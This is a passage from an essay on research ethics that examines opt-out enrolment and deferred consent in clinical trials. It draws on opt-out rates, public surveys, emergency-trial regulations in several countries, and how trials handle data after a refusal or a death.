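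Amended British regulations, in force since April 2026, allow simplified consent in some low-risk medicine trials that randomise groups. Separate health-service law lets researchers in England and Wales apply to use confidential records without consent.

Australia's *National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research* permits an opt-out approach for low-risk research that needs nearly everyone to take part. People must get clear information, a reasonable time to respond and a way to decline. *Improving outcomes for patients with lymphoma*, which describes a register covering Australia and New Zealand, notes that the national bodies in both countries also attach a public-interest condition. *Oral Nutritional Supplementation in Older Adults with a Hip Fracture* reports that the two countries' hip fracture register uses a waiver of consent in New South Wales, Queensland and South Australia,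 but an opt-out in Victoria, Tasmania, Western Australia and New Zealand.

### How many people opt out, and why

Opt-out rates vary widely between studies, even when researchers write to each person. Sandy and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used posted opt-outs. In one, on bowel cancer screening, 2.5% opted out, and in the other, on text messages to help people stop smoking, 1% did. In Nudge and DREAM about 10% did. *Opt-out as an acceptable method of obtaining consent in medical research* (Vellinga, Cormican and colleagues, 2011) reports a still higher rate in a study of antibiotic resistance in Irish general practice. The researchers wrote to adults who had given a urine sample, asking to see their doctors' records. The study was not a trial and did not change anyone's treatment.

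| Study | Setting | What patients were asked to accept | Opted out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge | Two health systems in Colorado | Text-message reminders and use of records | 906 of 9,046 (10.0%) |
| DREAM | One health area in north-east England | A trial run through a diabetes register | 477 of 4,577 (10.4%) |
| Irish antibiotic study | 22 general practices | Use of records only | 171 of 1,178 (14.5%) |

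These opt-out rates are far higher than the 0.14% in the Yorkshire lung screening trial, where most people had no full explanation of the research. The populations and studies differ too much to compare directly, but letters that explained the research well probably account for some of the gap. The highest rate comes from the study that required the least of patients. People evidently care about their records even when a study would not change their treatment.

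Vellinga and colleagues reasonably regard the 14.5% as a sign that patients were able to refuse. They also infer that the method is generally acceptable because they received only two complaints, but this is weaker evidence, since patients who never noticed the letter had nothing to complain about. Both complaints were about how the researchers had got the patient's address. An opt-out letter cannot avoid this problem, because someone must use patients' details to tell them that they may object to that use.

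The Irish figures also show how little active agreement an opt-out procedure collects. Only 193 people responded: 159 clearly opted out, 12 returned the letter unmarked, and 22 wrote that they wanted to take part. The researchers sensibly counted the unmarked letters as refusals. Another 24 letters came back because the address was wrong, and everybody else was silent.

Nudge provides the best information on who opts out. Patients over 80 were about five times as likely to opt out as those aged 50 or under, after adjustment for other characteristics. Black patients were about a third less likely to opt out than white patients, and Hispanic patients over 40% less likely. The opt-out rate was 20.2% at the health system for military veterans and 7.5% at the other, Denver Health, which serves many poorer people.

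Sandy and colleagues welcome the higher participation of Black and Hispanic patients, whom trials often underrepresent. The low opt-out rate behind it may well reflect willingness to take part, but it could also mean that fewer of these patients received, read or acted on the packet. The post office returned 5.2% of packets sent to Denver Health patients, compared with 0.1% of those sent to veterans. Staff excluded the patients whose packets came back, but with so many wrong addresses, other packets probably went to old addresses and were never returned. The investigators would have counted those patients as willing.

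In the Irish study, by contrast, people who opted out were similar in age and sex to those who stayed in. Those who opted out online were noticeably younger than those who opted out by post, which is a good reason to offer both.

About half of the people who opted out of Nudge filled in the survey on their reasons. The most common reason was a worry that the study would take too much time (46.6%), followed by not needing reminders (19.5%) and discomfort with the technology (18.6%). Fewer mentioned privacy (10.9%), risk to their health (8.4%) or distrust of the researchers (6.9%). The survey may understate distrust, because people who distrusted the researchers may have been less likely to complete it.

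Many of the people worried about time had probably misunderstood the study, which consisted mainly of text messages. Sandy and colleagues suggest explaining more clearly how small the commitment is, which might have kept some of them in. Some of the people who stayed in may also have misunderstood the study, imagining one they liked better than the real one. Patients don't need a good reason to refuse, and someone who finds reminders irritating has as much right to decline as someone who has studied the protocol and objects to its design.

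### Why a low opt-out rate can mislead

Unwilling people can end up in an opt-out trial because they miss the letter, or notice it but do not act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers write to 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 would refuse if asked directly. If 600 of those 1,000 notice the letter and 300 opt out, 700 unwilling patients remain enrolled.

- 1,000 patients would refuse.
- 600 of them notice the letter.
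- 300 of them opt out.
- 700 of them are enrolled against their wishes.

The published opt-out rate is 3%, yet about 7% of the 9,700 people enrolled did not want to be there.

The 700 consist of 400 people who never noticed the letter and 300 who noticed it but failed to act. The first group did not know that they had a choice, so their silence cannot be tacit consent. It is harder to say whether the second group consented. Some may have lost the form or found it too much trouble, while others may not have much minded staying in. If the researchers got everyone to notice the letter, the number enrolled against their wishes would fall from 700 to 500. If they instead made opting out so easy that everyone who noticed the letter and wanted to refuse did so, the number would fall to 400.

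The opt-out rate is *r* × *n* × *a*, where *r* is the share of patients who would refuse, *n* is the share of those patients who notice the letter, and *a* is the share of those noticing who act. Researchers usually know only the opt-out rate, so they can't tell how many unwilling patients they enrolled. In Nudge, 906 patients, or 10%, opted out. If 90% of unwilling patients noticed the packet and 90% of those acted, about 1,120 patients were unwilling and the trial enrolled roughly 210 of them. If the shares were 60% and 50%, as in the invented trial, about 3,020 were unwilling and the trial enrolled over 2,100 of them, a quarter of its participants.

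Researchers could narrow this range cheaply by telephoning a random sample of people who had not replied and asking whether they had seen the letter and whether they wanted to take part. A few hundred calls would give a rough estimate of how many unwilling people the procedure was enrolling.

Prior consent, by contrast, can exclude willing people who don't respond. If only a quarter of the 9,000 willing patients in the invented trial answered an invitation, the other 6,750 would be left out. In the bowel cancer screening study that Sandy and colleagues cite, 2.5% of people opted out under the opt-out procedure and 23.1% opted in under the opt-in procedure. If the two groups were similar, about three-quarters of people would have done nothing under either procedure, so the default would have determined whether they were included. It would be unjustified to assume that all of them were willing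 to take part or that all of them would have refused.

### Experiments that change the default

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to opt-in or opt-out recruitment. These experiments are often cited in discussions of opt-out trials, but the main ones tested opting out of being contacted, and each person still had to agree before joining.

*Effect of opt-in versus opt-out framing on trial recruitment* (Shah, Coratti and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment inside GAMEPAD, a trial of an exercise programme for people with narrowed leg arteries. The researchers emailed 5,176 patients. They sent the opt-in group a description of the trial and a link to its website, and did not follow up. In their email to the opt-out group, they presented the trial as part of standard care and told patients that a coordinator would ring to enrol them unless they opted out. A coordinator then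 rang the patients in this group.

The opt-out group did better at the early stages, with 10.7% creating an account on the trial's website and 3.6% eventually entering the trial, compared with 4.4% and 1.0% in the opt-in group. The largest relative gain was among Black patients (3.1% compared with 0.3%), though these percentages represent very few people.

The GAMEPAD comparison does not isolate the effect of the default, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, because only the opt-out group received telephone calls. The calls may explain most of the 2.6-percentage-point difference between the groups. In *Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials*, a Cochrane review of 91 recruitment experiments, Parker, Mongelli and colleagues (2026) find that telephoning people who have not answered a postal invitation raises recruitment by about 6 percentage points in trials where few people join.

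The email also raises an ethical problem. It described participation as part of standard care, which could lead patients to think their doctors had recommended it, although GAMEPAD was a research study with a comparison group. These patients had a chance to learn otherwise before consenting, but in a trial with opt-out enrolment there might be no later conversation to correct that impression.

*Behavioral Economic Framing for Enrollment and Retention of Patients* (Mehta, Teel and colleagues, 2025) found little difference between opt-in and opt-out enrolment in remote blood pressure monitoring when staff telephoned both groups. Patients of a Philadelphia practice were invited to measure their blood pressure at home. One group received an invitation letter, and the other received a letter with opt-out wording and the blood pressure monitor itself. Staff then rang patients in both groups up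 to three times. In the opt-in group 33.9% agreed to take part, compared with 37.5% in the opt-out group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.49). With about 170 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect, but sending a free monitor in advance did not make a large difference when staff still had to ring and ask patients to take part.

The Cochrane review gives a much larger figure, an increase of 19 percentage points from "opt-out consent", based on a single Australian study of 152 people. The uncertainty ranges from 3 to 35 points. Parker and colleagues rate the evidence as low-certainty and note that it applies mainly to better-off people over 50. In the original study, by Trevena, Irwig and Barratt in 2006, patients received a letter from their family doctor, and researchers then either contacted everyone who had not opted out or waited for patients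 to get in touch. This study therefore also tested opt-out from contact, although the review labels it "opt-out consent".

*A randomised controlled trial comparing opt-in and opt-out home visits* reports a similar experiment with people who had lost contact with a long-running study of children and their families. Researchers traced more of them by visiting everyone who had not refused a visit than by visiting only those who requested one, but this cost more. The few who had requested a visit were more willing to talk when the researcher arrived.

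| Experiment | What the default decided | Opt-in group | Opt-out group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMEPAD | Contact, with telephone calls for the opt-out group only | 1.0% entered the trial | 3.6% entered the trial |
| Blood pressure monitoring | The wording of an invitation and whether a monitor came with it | 33.9% consented | 37.5% consented |
| Trevena and colleagues | Contact | Lower recruitment | About 19 points higher |

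None of these experiments tested opt-out enrolment, and their results differ greatly from those of trials that used it. Nudge enrolled 86% of the patients to whom staff sent a packet, while GAMEPAD's opt-out emails and calls brought in under 4%. Taking part involved very different things in the two trials, and GAMEPAD also excluded some people who had agreed to join but already walked too much or too little. But much of the gap arises because Nudge enrolled patients who didn't reply and GAMEPAD didn't. The modest effects in these experiments don't show how strongly opt-out enrolment affects who takes part, since opt-out of contact gives researchers more chances to ask but doesn't let them proceed without an answer.

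There is also little evidence about consent defaults in research that only uses medical records. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a systematic review of such research, found only two studies with an opt-out.

### Asking the public

Surveys can reach people who would never fill in an opt-out form, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In *Pragmatic Randomized Trials Without Standard Informed Consent?* (2015), Nayak, Wendler and colleagues surveyed 2,130 American adults about low-risk trials of common treatments. Respondents chose between written consent and one alternative, either a general notice or a spoken agreement. Depending on the version they read, 60% to 72% recommended written consent. Most respondents thought the trials added no risk, and a majority of those still recommended written consent.

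Dialysis patients seemed more relaxed when researchers asked what they would accept. In *Willingness to participate in pragmatic dialysis trials*, Courtright, Halpern and colleagues (2017) showed 200 patients and 203 kidney specialists descriptions of a hypothetical trial of blood pressure treatment. The descriptions varied the consent procedure, the burden on patients and the doctor's freedom to choose treatment. Each person read eight and said whether they would be willing for their clinic to take part.

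| Consent procedure | Patients willing | Doctors willing |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 84% | 77% |
| Opt-out | 82% | 69% |
| Notification only | 81% | 62% |
| No notification | 66% | 36% |

Patients cared much more about being told than about which procedure followed. Removing the opt-out but keeping the notice lowered support by one percentage point, while removing the notice as well lowered it by another 15. Doctors were more troubled than patients at every step. The survey may somewhat overstate support for opt-out trials, because fewer than half of the eligible patients approached completed it, and people who turn down a survey about research may also be more inclined to turn down research. Patients who distrusted the health system were also less willing to take part in the hypothetical trial, which adds to this concern.

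Miller, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials*, asked 2,004 American adults about a different procedure, in which researchers randomise patients first and then seek consent only from those offered the new treatment. The others continue their usual care and are never told about the trial, though they have previously given broad permission for research on their records. Of the respondents, 75.4% would recommend that an ethics committee approve such a trial, but only 53.2% said they would be content to be in the comparison group without being told, and 59.8% would accept being randomised before anyone had talked to them.

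This 22-point gap between approving of a trial and being content to be enrolled without being told is a reason for caution about surveys that measure only approval. Respondents may think that a trial is good for society and still want to know if they are in it. The finding cannot be applied directly to opt-out enrolment, which gives people notice and a chance to refuse, but it suggests that a committee should ask members of the public how they would feel as participants as well as whether the study should go ahead.

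### From attitudes to ethics

Even a perfect survey would show only what people think, and a majority can be mistaken about ethics. Its approval of a procedure therefore does not establish that researchers may use it on everyone. Morain and Largent took up this problem of getting an "ought" from an "is" in *Public Attitudes toward Consent When Research Is Integrated into Care* (2021).

They argue that attitudes should inform the decision but not settle it. They recommend giving more weight to what people find acceptable than to what they would ideally choose, and more to informed views than to first reactions. They also urge caution about following the majority and accept that other moral considerations can sometimes override the data.

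The surveys seem to conflict partly because they asked different questions. Nayak and colleagues asked people to choose between procedures, and most chose the one that gave them the most say. Courtright and colleagues asked whether people would go along with a trial, and most would do so under any procedure that included a notice. Someone can prefer a consent form and still find a good opt-out letter acceptable. How much weight that preference deserves depends on how difficult it would be to honour. If a nurse could ask for consent in two minutes, it is hard to justify using a procedure the patient would only tolerate.

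Informed views are hard to obtain. Courtright and colleagues showed patients a three-minute video about research before asking for their opinions. Miller and colleagues found that respondents who understood the procedure better were more likely to approve of it, by about 13 percentage points. The survey did not test whether explaining the procedure would change anyone's mind, and respondents who understood more may also have differed in other ways, so supporters of these trials can't assume that educating the public would raise approval. A real trial also enrols people with whatever understanding they have, which may come from a glance at a poster rather than a video and a quiz.

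The caution about majorities matters most for people who object. In the dialysis survey, 18% of patients' answers were unfavourable even when the imaginary trial offered an opt-out, and the majority cannot consent on behalf of people who object. Majority support is a better argument in a trial like Nudge, where objectors can return a form and receive no messages, than in one like RESOLVE, where they can withhold their data but the unit still changes its machines. In trials like RESOLVE, investigators need a separate justification for exposing people who have said no, and some ethicists seek part of it in consulting the community beforehand.

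## What consent given after enrolment can authorise

Letters and reply slips do not work in many emergency trials. A patient with a severe head injury cannot read or answer them, and the time for treatment may run out before anyone finds a relative. Under deferred consent, doctors assign the treatment first and ask for consent to the trial later. Some of these trials test drugs that can cause fatal bleeding, so it matters a great deal what consent can still authorise after the treatment has been assigned.

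### How regulators have treated deferred consent

Norman Fost and John Robertson first described deferred consent in *Deferring Consent with Incompetent Patients in an Intensive Care Unit* (1980). *How experience makes a difference* (Woolfall, Frith and colleagues, 2013) explains that researchers ask the patient for consent after enrolment if she can decide by then, and otherwise ask a surrogate.

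American researchers used deferred consent in resuscitation studies until 1993, when regulators rejected it. Biros (2003), in *Research Without Consent*, traces the ban mainly to a trial of a drug for severe head injuries. The ethics committee at the University of Nebraska thought investigators had almost no chance of reaching family in time, so it let them defer consent when they could not find a relative. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then questioned whether this was legal.

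On 12 August 1993 HHS, the American health department, sent research institutions a letter entitled *Informed Consent, Legally Effective and Prospectively Obtained*, which stated that "deferred consent" or "ratification" did not count as informed consent under its rules. Committees could still waive consent for medical research, but only if the risk was minimal, which ruled out much emergency research. Biros describes the letter as an order to stop all studies that used deferred consent. In the letter, HHS only urged institutions to review their procedures, but they could hardly keep using deferred consent after the department had called it invalid. The letter is still on the HHS website, on a page last reviewed in June 2026.

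The FDA took the same view. Its *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent; Proposed Rule* (1995) called deferred consent "post-hoc ratification" and denied that it was genuine consent, because neither the patient nor her representative had any opportunity to prevent the treatment. According to Biros, however, the agency acknowledged that it had previously approved some trials that used the procedure.

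In September 1993 the FDA's commissioner wrote that prior consent was not always possible and that the country needed an agreed way to enrol patients who could not give it. In 1996 the United States created a narrow exception to prior consent for some emergency trials. American regulators therefore allowed some enrolment without prior consent, but they did not accept that a later agreement made up for its absence.

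Europe took longer to address the problem. A European directive that member states had to apply from 2004 made no provision for emergencies. *What Parents of Children Who Have Received Emergency Care Think* explains that member states had to either depart from the directive or accept less emergency research. Britain changed its law in 2006 for adults who lacked capacity and in 2008 for children. *How parents and practitioners experience research without prior consent* reports that about half of the European Union's members made similar changes for children.

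The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) replaced the directive and covers emergencies in Article 35. Under this article, part of the chapter *Protection of Subjects and Informed Consent*, investigators can enrol a patient before getting consent if six conditions hold:

- A sudden, serious condition leaves her unable to consent.
- There are scientific grounds to expect that taking part could benefit her directly.
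- Investigators cannot inform her legal representative and get consent in the time available for treatment.
- They know of no earlier objection from her.
- The trial concerns the condition that prevents her from consenting, and researchers could run it only in emergencies.
- The trial adds no more than minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment.

Investigators must then seek consent without undue delay. The article is not quite consistent about what this consent is for. It first allows investigators to obtain consent "to participate" after enrolment, but the paragraph on what they must ask for mentions only consent to continue.

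Canada's national research ethics policy, *TCPS 2 (2022)*, has a similar list in Article 3.8, but allows more risk than standard care if the prospect of direct benefit to the patient clearly justifies it. Researchers must later seek consent for the patient to continue and for any further research tests. The policy calls this procedure an "exception to consent", while the University of Alberta's *Deferred Consent Guidelines and Template* (2023), which gives investigators a form to use under the same article, calls it "deferred consent".

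In Britain, *Amendment of the Clinical Trials Regulations* lets investigators act before getting consent in drug trials where both the treatment and the research are urgent, if they follow a procedure that an ethics committee has approved. The simplified consent that Britain introduced in April 2026 for low-risk drug trials does not extend this exception. Health Research Authority guidance requires sponsors who use the simplified arrangements to get explicit consent before recruiting anyone.

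### The objection from timing

The FDA's objection is part of a more general argument about what consent does:

1. Consent permits an act that would otherwise infringe a person's rights.
2. A permission covers an act only if the person gives it before the act takes place.
3. By the time researchers ask for deferred consent, they have already enrolled the patient and begun to treat her.
4. Therefore her "yes" cannot have permitted the enrolment or the treatment she has already had.

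Suppose a man borrows his neighbour's car without asking, and the next day she says she doesn't mind. She may have forgiven him or decided there was nothing to forgive, but he still took the car without permission. Her answer may well give him permission to borrow it again.

The FDA emphasised control more than timing, arguing that people cannot consent to something they had no power to prevent. In practice, arguments based on control and on timing nearly always lead to the same result. For example, a patient who wakes halfway through a week of treatment can permit or prevent only the second half.

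The argument does not show that researchers wronged anyone. Doctors treat unconscious patients every day without consent, and a committee may have good reasons to let researchers enrol such patients in a trial without it. But those reasons have to justify the enrolment at the time it happens, whether or not the patient later consents.

### What a later "yes" can do

Defenders of deferred consent can correctly reply that it authorises the parts of the trial that have not happened yet. For those parts it is simply prior consent, and how much it covers depends on how much of the trial remains.

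Three trials illustrate the range. DUMAS, a Dutch stroke trial, compares the standard clot-dissolving drug with a small dose of it followed by a newer drug. *Dual thrombolytic therapy with mutant pro-urokinase and small bolus alteplase* (van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. BathMat tests an inflatable mat that helps staff reposition patients lying face down on a ventilator (Condry, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025, *A randomised crossover trial of staff time with proned patients*). PRESSURE tests whether critically ill children do better if doctors accept lower blood pressure and so use less treatment to raise it. *Protocolized Evaluation of Permissive Blood Pressure Targets Versus Usual Care (PRESSURE)* (Viola, Broomhall and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan.

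| Trial | How long the assigned treatment lasts | What a refusal can usually still stop |
|---|---|---|
| DUMAS | About an hour | Research scans, a telephone interview at 30 days and most use of the patient's data |
| BathMat | One or more sessions of about 16 hours | Later sessions, if a relative objects in time; the patient herself usually recovers too late |
| PRESSURE | Often several days | The rest of the treatment, if the child still needs it |

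In DUMAS the treatment is the main danger, since the standard drug alone causes serious brain bleeding in 6–7% of patients. The drug has normally finished before anyone asks for consent, so that consent mostly covers follow-up and data. Woolfall and colleagues report the criticism that deferred consent leaves out the most important function of consent, which is to permit a person's entry into a study.

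A bolder reply is to deny premise 2 and say that the patient ratifies what the researchers did. In commercial law, a firm can ratify a contract that an employee signed without authority, and courts may then treat it as binding from the day of signing. This works because the law can decide when a contract's rights and duties begin. But ratification cannot change the fact that a patient was unconscious when she was injected and had no choice about it.

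If a later "yes" could ratify the injection and make it permissible, a later "no" would presumably make it impermissible. A doctor could give two patients the same drug in the same circumstances, and whether each injection was right would depend on what the patients said two days later. If a patient died before anyone could ask, the doctor would never have had permission. Researchers need a justification that covers all these patients when treatment starts, and only the committee's approval and the reasons behind it can provide one.

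Afterwards, the patient can only give up a complaint or say that she endorses the decision, and even this is hard to interpret. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) records a comment from an opponent of the emergency rule, who thought that high rates of agreement among families showed how little they knew about bad outcomes, such as a relative surviving in a vegetative state. A high rate of agreement can't prove whether families were well informed.

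A better reply is that deferred consent gives patients control as soon as they can use it. In its 1996 rule, the FDA cited the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics, which holds that researchers should periodically reassess whether a person lacks autonomy. Someone who was unconscious on Monday may be able to decide on Wednesday, and continuing to treat her as if she couldn't would be a further failure of respect. This is a strong argument for asking promptly, but it applies only if the researchers have already acted without her consent on Monday.

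How much control the patient has also depends on the procedure. In BathMat, staff first ask a relative or close friend what she would probably want, ideally within 24 to 48 hours. When she recovers, her own decision overrides that answer. If she has already gone home, staff try to telephone at least three times and then send a letter explaining that the trial will use her data unless she objects. The letter turns deferred consent into an opt-out and, as with other opt-outs, she may not read it. A patient can therefore go through the whole trial without consenting to any of it.

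Other defenders compare deferred consent favourably with a signature obtained in a crisis. Woolfall and colleagues describe the view that it is needlessly cruel to ask parents to consider a trial while doctors are trying to save their child. Even a brief explanation may distress them or delay treatment, and they may not take it in. Parents who hear about the trial a day or two later can ask questions and think about the answer. But parents may understand more during the emergency than this view assumes. In the team's survey of 45 doctors and nurses, 26 thought families understood trial information well or very well in emergencies, and 14 were unsure.

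If parents cannot understand, a rushed signature is not valid consent either. Deferring the question may then be kinder and more honest, because nobody pretends that the parents made an informed choice. Either way, the child is enrolled without valid consent. But asking beforehand lets a frightened parent say "no" and keep the child out. CATCH, a British trial of ways to prevent infections from children's catheters, tried to preserve some of that control. Where appropriate, staff gave parents brief information before randomisation, followed by a full explanation and a request for consent, ideally within 48 hours. This is a sensible compromise when a parent is present and able to listen.

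The arguments from control and fairness are good defences of the practice, and so is the argument that without trials patients will keep getting untested emergency treatments, but none of them shows that the patient consented to enrolment. Only the argument from continuation rests on real consent, and that consent covers only the rest of the trial and the use of the data.

### The name

Some critics quoted by Woolfall and colleagues call deferred consent a dishonest attempt to justify recruiting people without consent. This is unfair to investigators who explain exactly what they did, but the name can mislead people into thinking that deferred consent is the same as prior consent, only given later. It covers less than prior consent would have, and it may never be given.

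Many investigators now write "research without prior consent" instead of "deferred consent", sometimes with the older term in brackets. The newer name makes it clear to a committee that it must justify enrolling people who have not agreed, and does not imply that agreement will follow. *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research* lists other terms used in trials of brain injury, including "delayed consent", "reconsent" and "consent to continued participation". "Reconsent" is the worst of these, since the patient has not consented before. "Consent to continued participation" accurately describes what a "yes" permits, but omits the enrolment that came first.

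### Data after a refusal or a death

European law gives a patient who refuses consent after treatment more say over her data than one who consented at the start and later withdraws. Under Article 28 of the *Protection of Subjects and Informed Consent* chapter, withdrawing does not stop researchers from using data they collected while consent was in force. Under Article 35, investigators must tell a patient who refuses deferred consent that she has a right to object to the use of data from the trial. The difference makes sense because nobody with authority over the refusing patient's data ever agreed to its collection.

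The article on emergencies in the Government of Canada's policy does not cover what happens to data after consent is refused. A separate passage, on studies that are explained to participants afterwards, allows ethics committees to deny withdrawal of data if researchers prove that it would invalidate the results. The policy adds that invalidating a study's results may show a lack of respect for everyone else who contributed to it.

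DUMAS, BathMat and PRESSURE each handle the problem differently.

| Trial | If the patient or family refuses | If the patient dies before anyone asks |
|---|---|---|
| DUMAS | Staff delete everything except an anonymised record of any serious brain bleeding or death in hospital | Staff inform a representative, but the data stay in and the family cannot opt out |
| BathMat | Staff keep existing data and enter the minimum needed for the main outcome, unless someone asks them to remove it all | Staff seek the opinion of an independent person and use only data for the main outcome |
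| PRESSURE | Staff keep existing data and collect a minimal set including the main outcome, unless the family asks for removal | The main analysis includes the child unless the family asks for removal |

In DUMAS, a family has less say if the patient dies before anyone asks for consent than if the patient survives but cannot speak. van der Ende and colleagues explain that letting families remove patients who have died from the trial could bias the results. That reason is statistically sound, but it also applies to removing survivors. The better reason for the difference is ethical, because a living patient's refusal protects someone who still has a private life and a future. Other trials give bereaved families a choice. *FIRST-line support for Assistance in Breathing in Children (FIRST-ABC)* describes a pilot trial of breathing support that used a postal opt-out if a child had died or gone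 home before staff obtained consent.

Condry and colleagues defend keeping minimal data because patients who die cannot refuse. If only survivors can remove their data, deaths will make up too large a share of what is left. This matters in a trial that measures survival, but less in BathMat, where the main outcome is the staff time needed to reposition a patient. However, keeping a record of how many nurses turned a patient, and how long they took, hardly intrudes on her privacy.

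### When honouring a refusal misleads other patients

Suppose an emergency trial has two arms of 500 patients and 100 die in each, so the true death rate is 20% in both. In one arm, 40 survivors with serious disabilities refuse consent, and the researchers delete their data. Nobody in the other arm refuses.

| | Arm with refusals | Other arm |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 500 | 500 |
| Deaths | 100 | 100 |
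| True death rate | 20% | 20% |
| Records deleted | 40 | 0 |
| Apparent death rate | 100/460, or 21.7% | 100/500, or 20% |

The treatment in the first arm now looks deadlier than the other, although it killed no more people. Doctors might reject a treatment that works just as well.

Deletion can also hide harm. Suppose the treatment in the first arm really does leave more people disabled: 140 of its 500 patients (28%), compared with 100 of 500 (20%) in the other arm. If 40 of those 140 refuse and the researchers delete their data, 100 disabled patients remain among 460, or 21.7%. The difference between the arms shrinks from eight percentage points to less than two. Van der Ende and colleagues worry about this kind of error because patients who suffer serious side effects may be more likely to refuse. The error endangers people including patients still joining the trial, whose safety depends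 on the investigators noticing harm early.

The distortion depends on how unevenly refusals are split between the trial groups. Viola and colleagues designed PRESSURE to detect a fall in deaths from 13% to 11%, and allowed for 10% of families to refuse or withdraw. If 10% of families in the group with the 13% death rate refused, all with surviving children, deleting their data would raise that group's apparent death rate to 14.4%. That error is more than half the difference the trial was meant to detect. If 10% of the other group also refused, again all with surviving children, its apparent rate would rise to 12.2%, and the gap between the groups would be 2.2 percentage points instead of 2. Researchers cannot know in advance which pattern they will get.

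Researchers can easily solve part of the problem by keeping a count of refusals in each arm. All 40 people in the invented trial were alive when they refused, so researchers could work out from the count that 100 of 500 patients had died by then, without using anyone's medical details. The count would not show later deaths or disabilities. DUMAS's safety registry would record deaths in hospital and serious brain bleeding, but not long-term disability. The approach in BathMat and PRESSURE would record long-term disability only if it were part of the minimal data, and only for people who did not insist on complete removal.

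Keeping a small anonymous record therefore seems justified in trials where a biased result could harm other patients. It does not expose the person to any further treatment, and the loss of privacy is slight. But it overrides part of what she asked for, so researchers should keep only what they need to detect serious harm and make the comparison fair.

When researchers ask for consent, they should also explain what data they will keep if the patient refuses. A patient who says "I don't want to be in your study" may well assume that they will delete everything, but in BathMat or PRESSURE they would keep some of her data unless she or her family specifically asked them not to. Staff can prevent this misunderstanding by asking separately about further treatment, access to her records and the data they already have. If they will record her outcome whatever she answers, they should tell her so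 rather than ask her permission.

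## Deferred consent in emergency trials with adults and children

Most people who have answered questions about deferred consent accept it. Fitzpatrick, Wood and Shepherd (2022), in *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting*, reviewed 27 studies of attitudes to its use with adults. Ten concerned hypothetical trials and the rest concerned real experience of emergency research. Even among studies with favourable results, acceptance ranged from 50% to 95.6%.

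Much of that variation probably reflects risk. The highest figure came from NICE-SUGAR, a trial of blood sugar targets in intensive care. In a low-risk study of bacteria living in patients' bodies, 73% accepted deferred consent. In every study that varied the risk of a hypothetical trial, acceptance fell as the risk rose. But the studies also asked different questions, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues warn that they cannot reliably attribute differences in the results to differences between the trials.

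Three studies, all of people who had had heart attacks or strokes, found mostly negative views. In one, 30 American heart attack patients were interviewed about imaginary trials. They opposed deferred consent for trials of procedures but were more willing to accept it for approved drugs. Another surveyed people in ESCAPE, a trial of thrombectomy, in which doctors pull a clot out of a blocked artery in the brain, and 78% opposed the way the trial had enrolled patients. The third, by Dickert, Scicluna and colleagues (2019), in *Emergency Consent*, covered patients and relatives from real heart attack and stroke trials. Fitzpatrick and colleagues doubt that this third study supports firm conclusions, because respondents may have misremembered events. That criticism is fair, but it applies just as much to several of the favourable studies, which questioned people months or years later.

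Fitzpatrick and colleagues point to the risk of the procedure as an explanation for the ESCAPE result. van den Bos, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Patient and proxies' attitudes towards deferred consent in randomised trials*, suggest instead that patients resented missing a treatment that turned out to work very well. When they interviewed 23 people from four later Dutch stroke trials, three of which involved thrombectomy, 20 found deferred consent acceptable. This suggests that people do not object to deferred consent in every trial involving the procedure. However, all 23 had agreed to both the original trial and the interview, and ESCAPE's survey was also small, with 33 people answering its first questionnaire.

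### Approval from people in real trials

The Dutch ULTRA trial tested whether very early treatment with a drug that reduces bleeding would help people with a burst artery around the brain. For *Deferred Consent in an Acute Stroke Trial*, Koopman, Verbaan and colleagues (2021) sent questionnaires to 135 patients, or to the relatives who had decided for them. Of the 89 who replied, 82 (92%) agreed with using deferred consent, one disagreed and six skipped the question. Nobody reported losing trust in doctors or research.

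Yet when asked which procedure they preferred, only 31 (35%) chose deferred consent. Another 32 had no preference, 15 would rather have been asked first, and eight preferred to agree to research without hearing what it involved. Some people therefore accepted a procedure they would not have chosen. The letter sent with the questionnaire may also have encouraged agreement, because it explained why the trial had deferred consent and said that the drug was considered safe and that an ethics committee had given its approval. Koopman and colleagues think a fuller explanation may be one reason their respondents were more favourable than ESCAPE's. People may have agreed because they understood the procedure better, or because the letter gave only arguments in favour of it.

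INCEPTION, another Dutch trial, compared ordinary resuscitation with a more drastic treatment, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. Its patients' hearts had stopped outside hospital and had not responded to the first attempts to restart them. Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent*, sent out 38 questionnaires and got 32 back, typically more than four years after the emergency. Twenty-six respondents (81.3%) supported enrolling patients without prior consent and three (9.4%) opposed it. One respondent objected that prolonged resuscitation could damage a survivor's quality of life. Eussen and colleagues suggest that people may accept a risky treatment more readily when patients are very likely to die without it.

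The CATCH trial used both prior and deferred consent, which allows a rare comparison between them. It tested three kinds of catheter that British hospitals already used for children. Staff asked parents for consent before a child's planned surgery, but in an emergency they usually asked afterwards. *How parents and practitioners experience research without prior consent (deferred consent)* (Woolfall, Frith and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 157 parents from the emergency group and 118 from the planned group. About 93% of the emergency group and 97% of the planned group were satisfied with the consent process, and no parent in either was dissatisfied.

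Interviews with 20 of these families revealed more unease. About half of the parents who recalled their first reaction to deferred consent had been surprised or shocked, and one mother said she had been unhappy that staff hadn't asked first. Their concern faded once staff explained why they had waited to ask and that the catheters were already in routine use. None of the doctors and nurses in the study's focus groups described such reactions, so investigators who rely on their staff's impressions may miss them.

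Many of the parents would have worried more about a new drug or a major change in their child's care, so their approval is weak evidence of how parents would view riskier trials.

Surveys of doctors can also miss opposition to deferred consent if they include only hospitals that joined the trial. All 13 doctors from hospitals that took part in ULTRA considered its deferred consent ethically acceptable, but five of the seven from hospitals that had declined to take part did not.

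### What people knew

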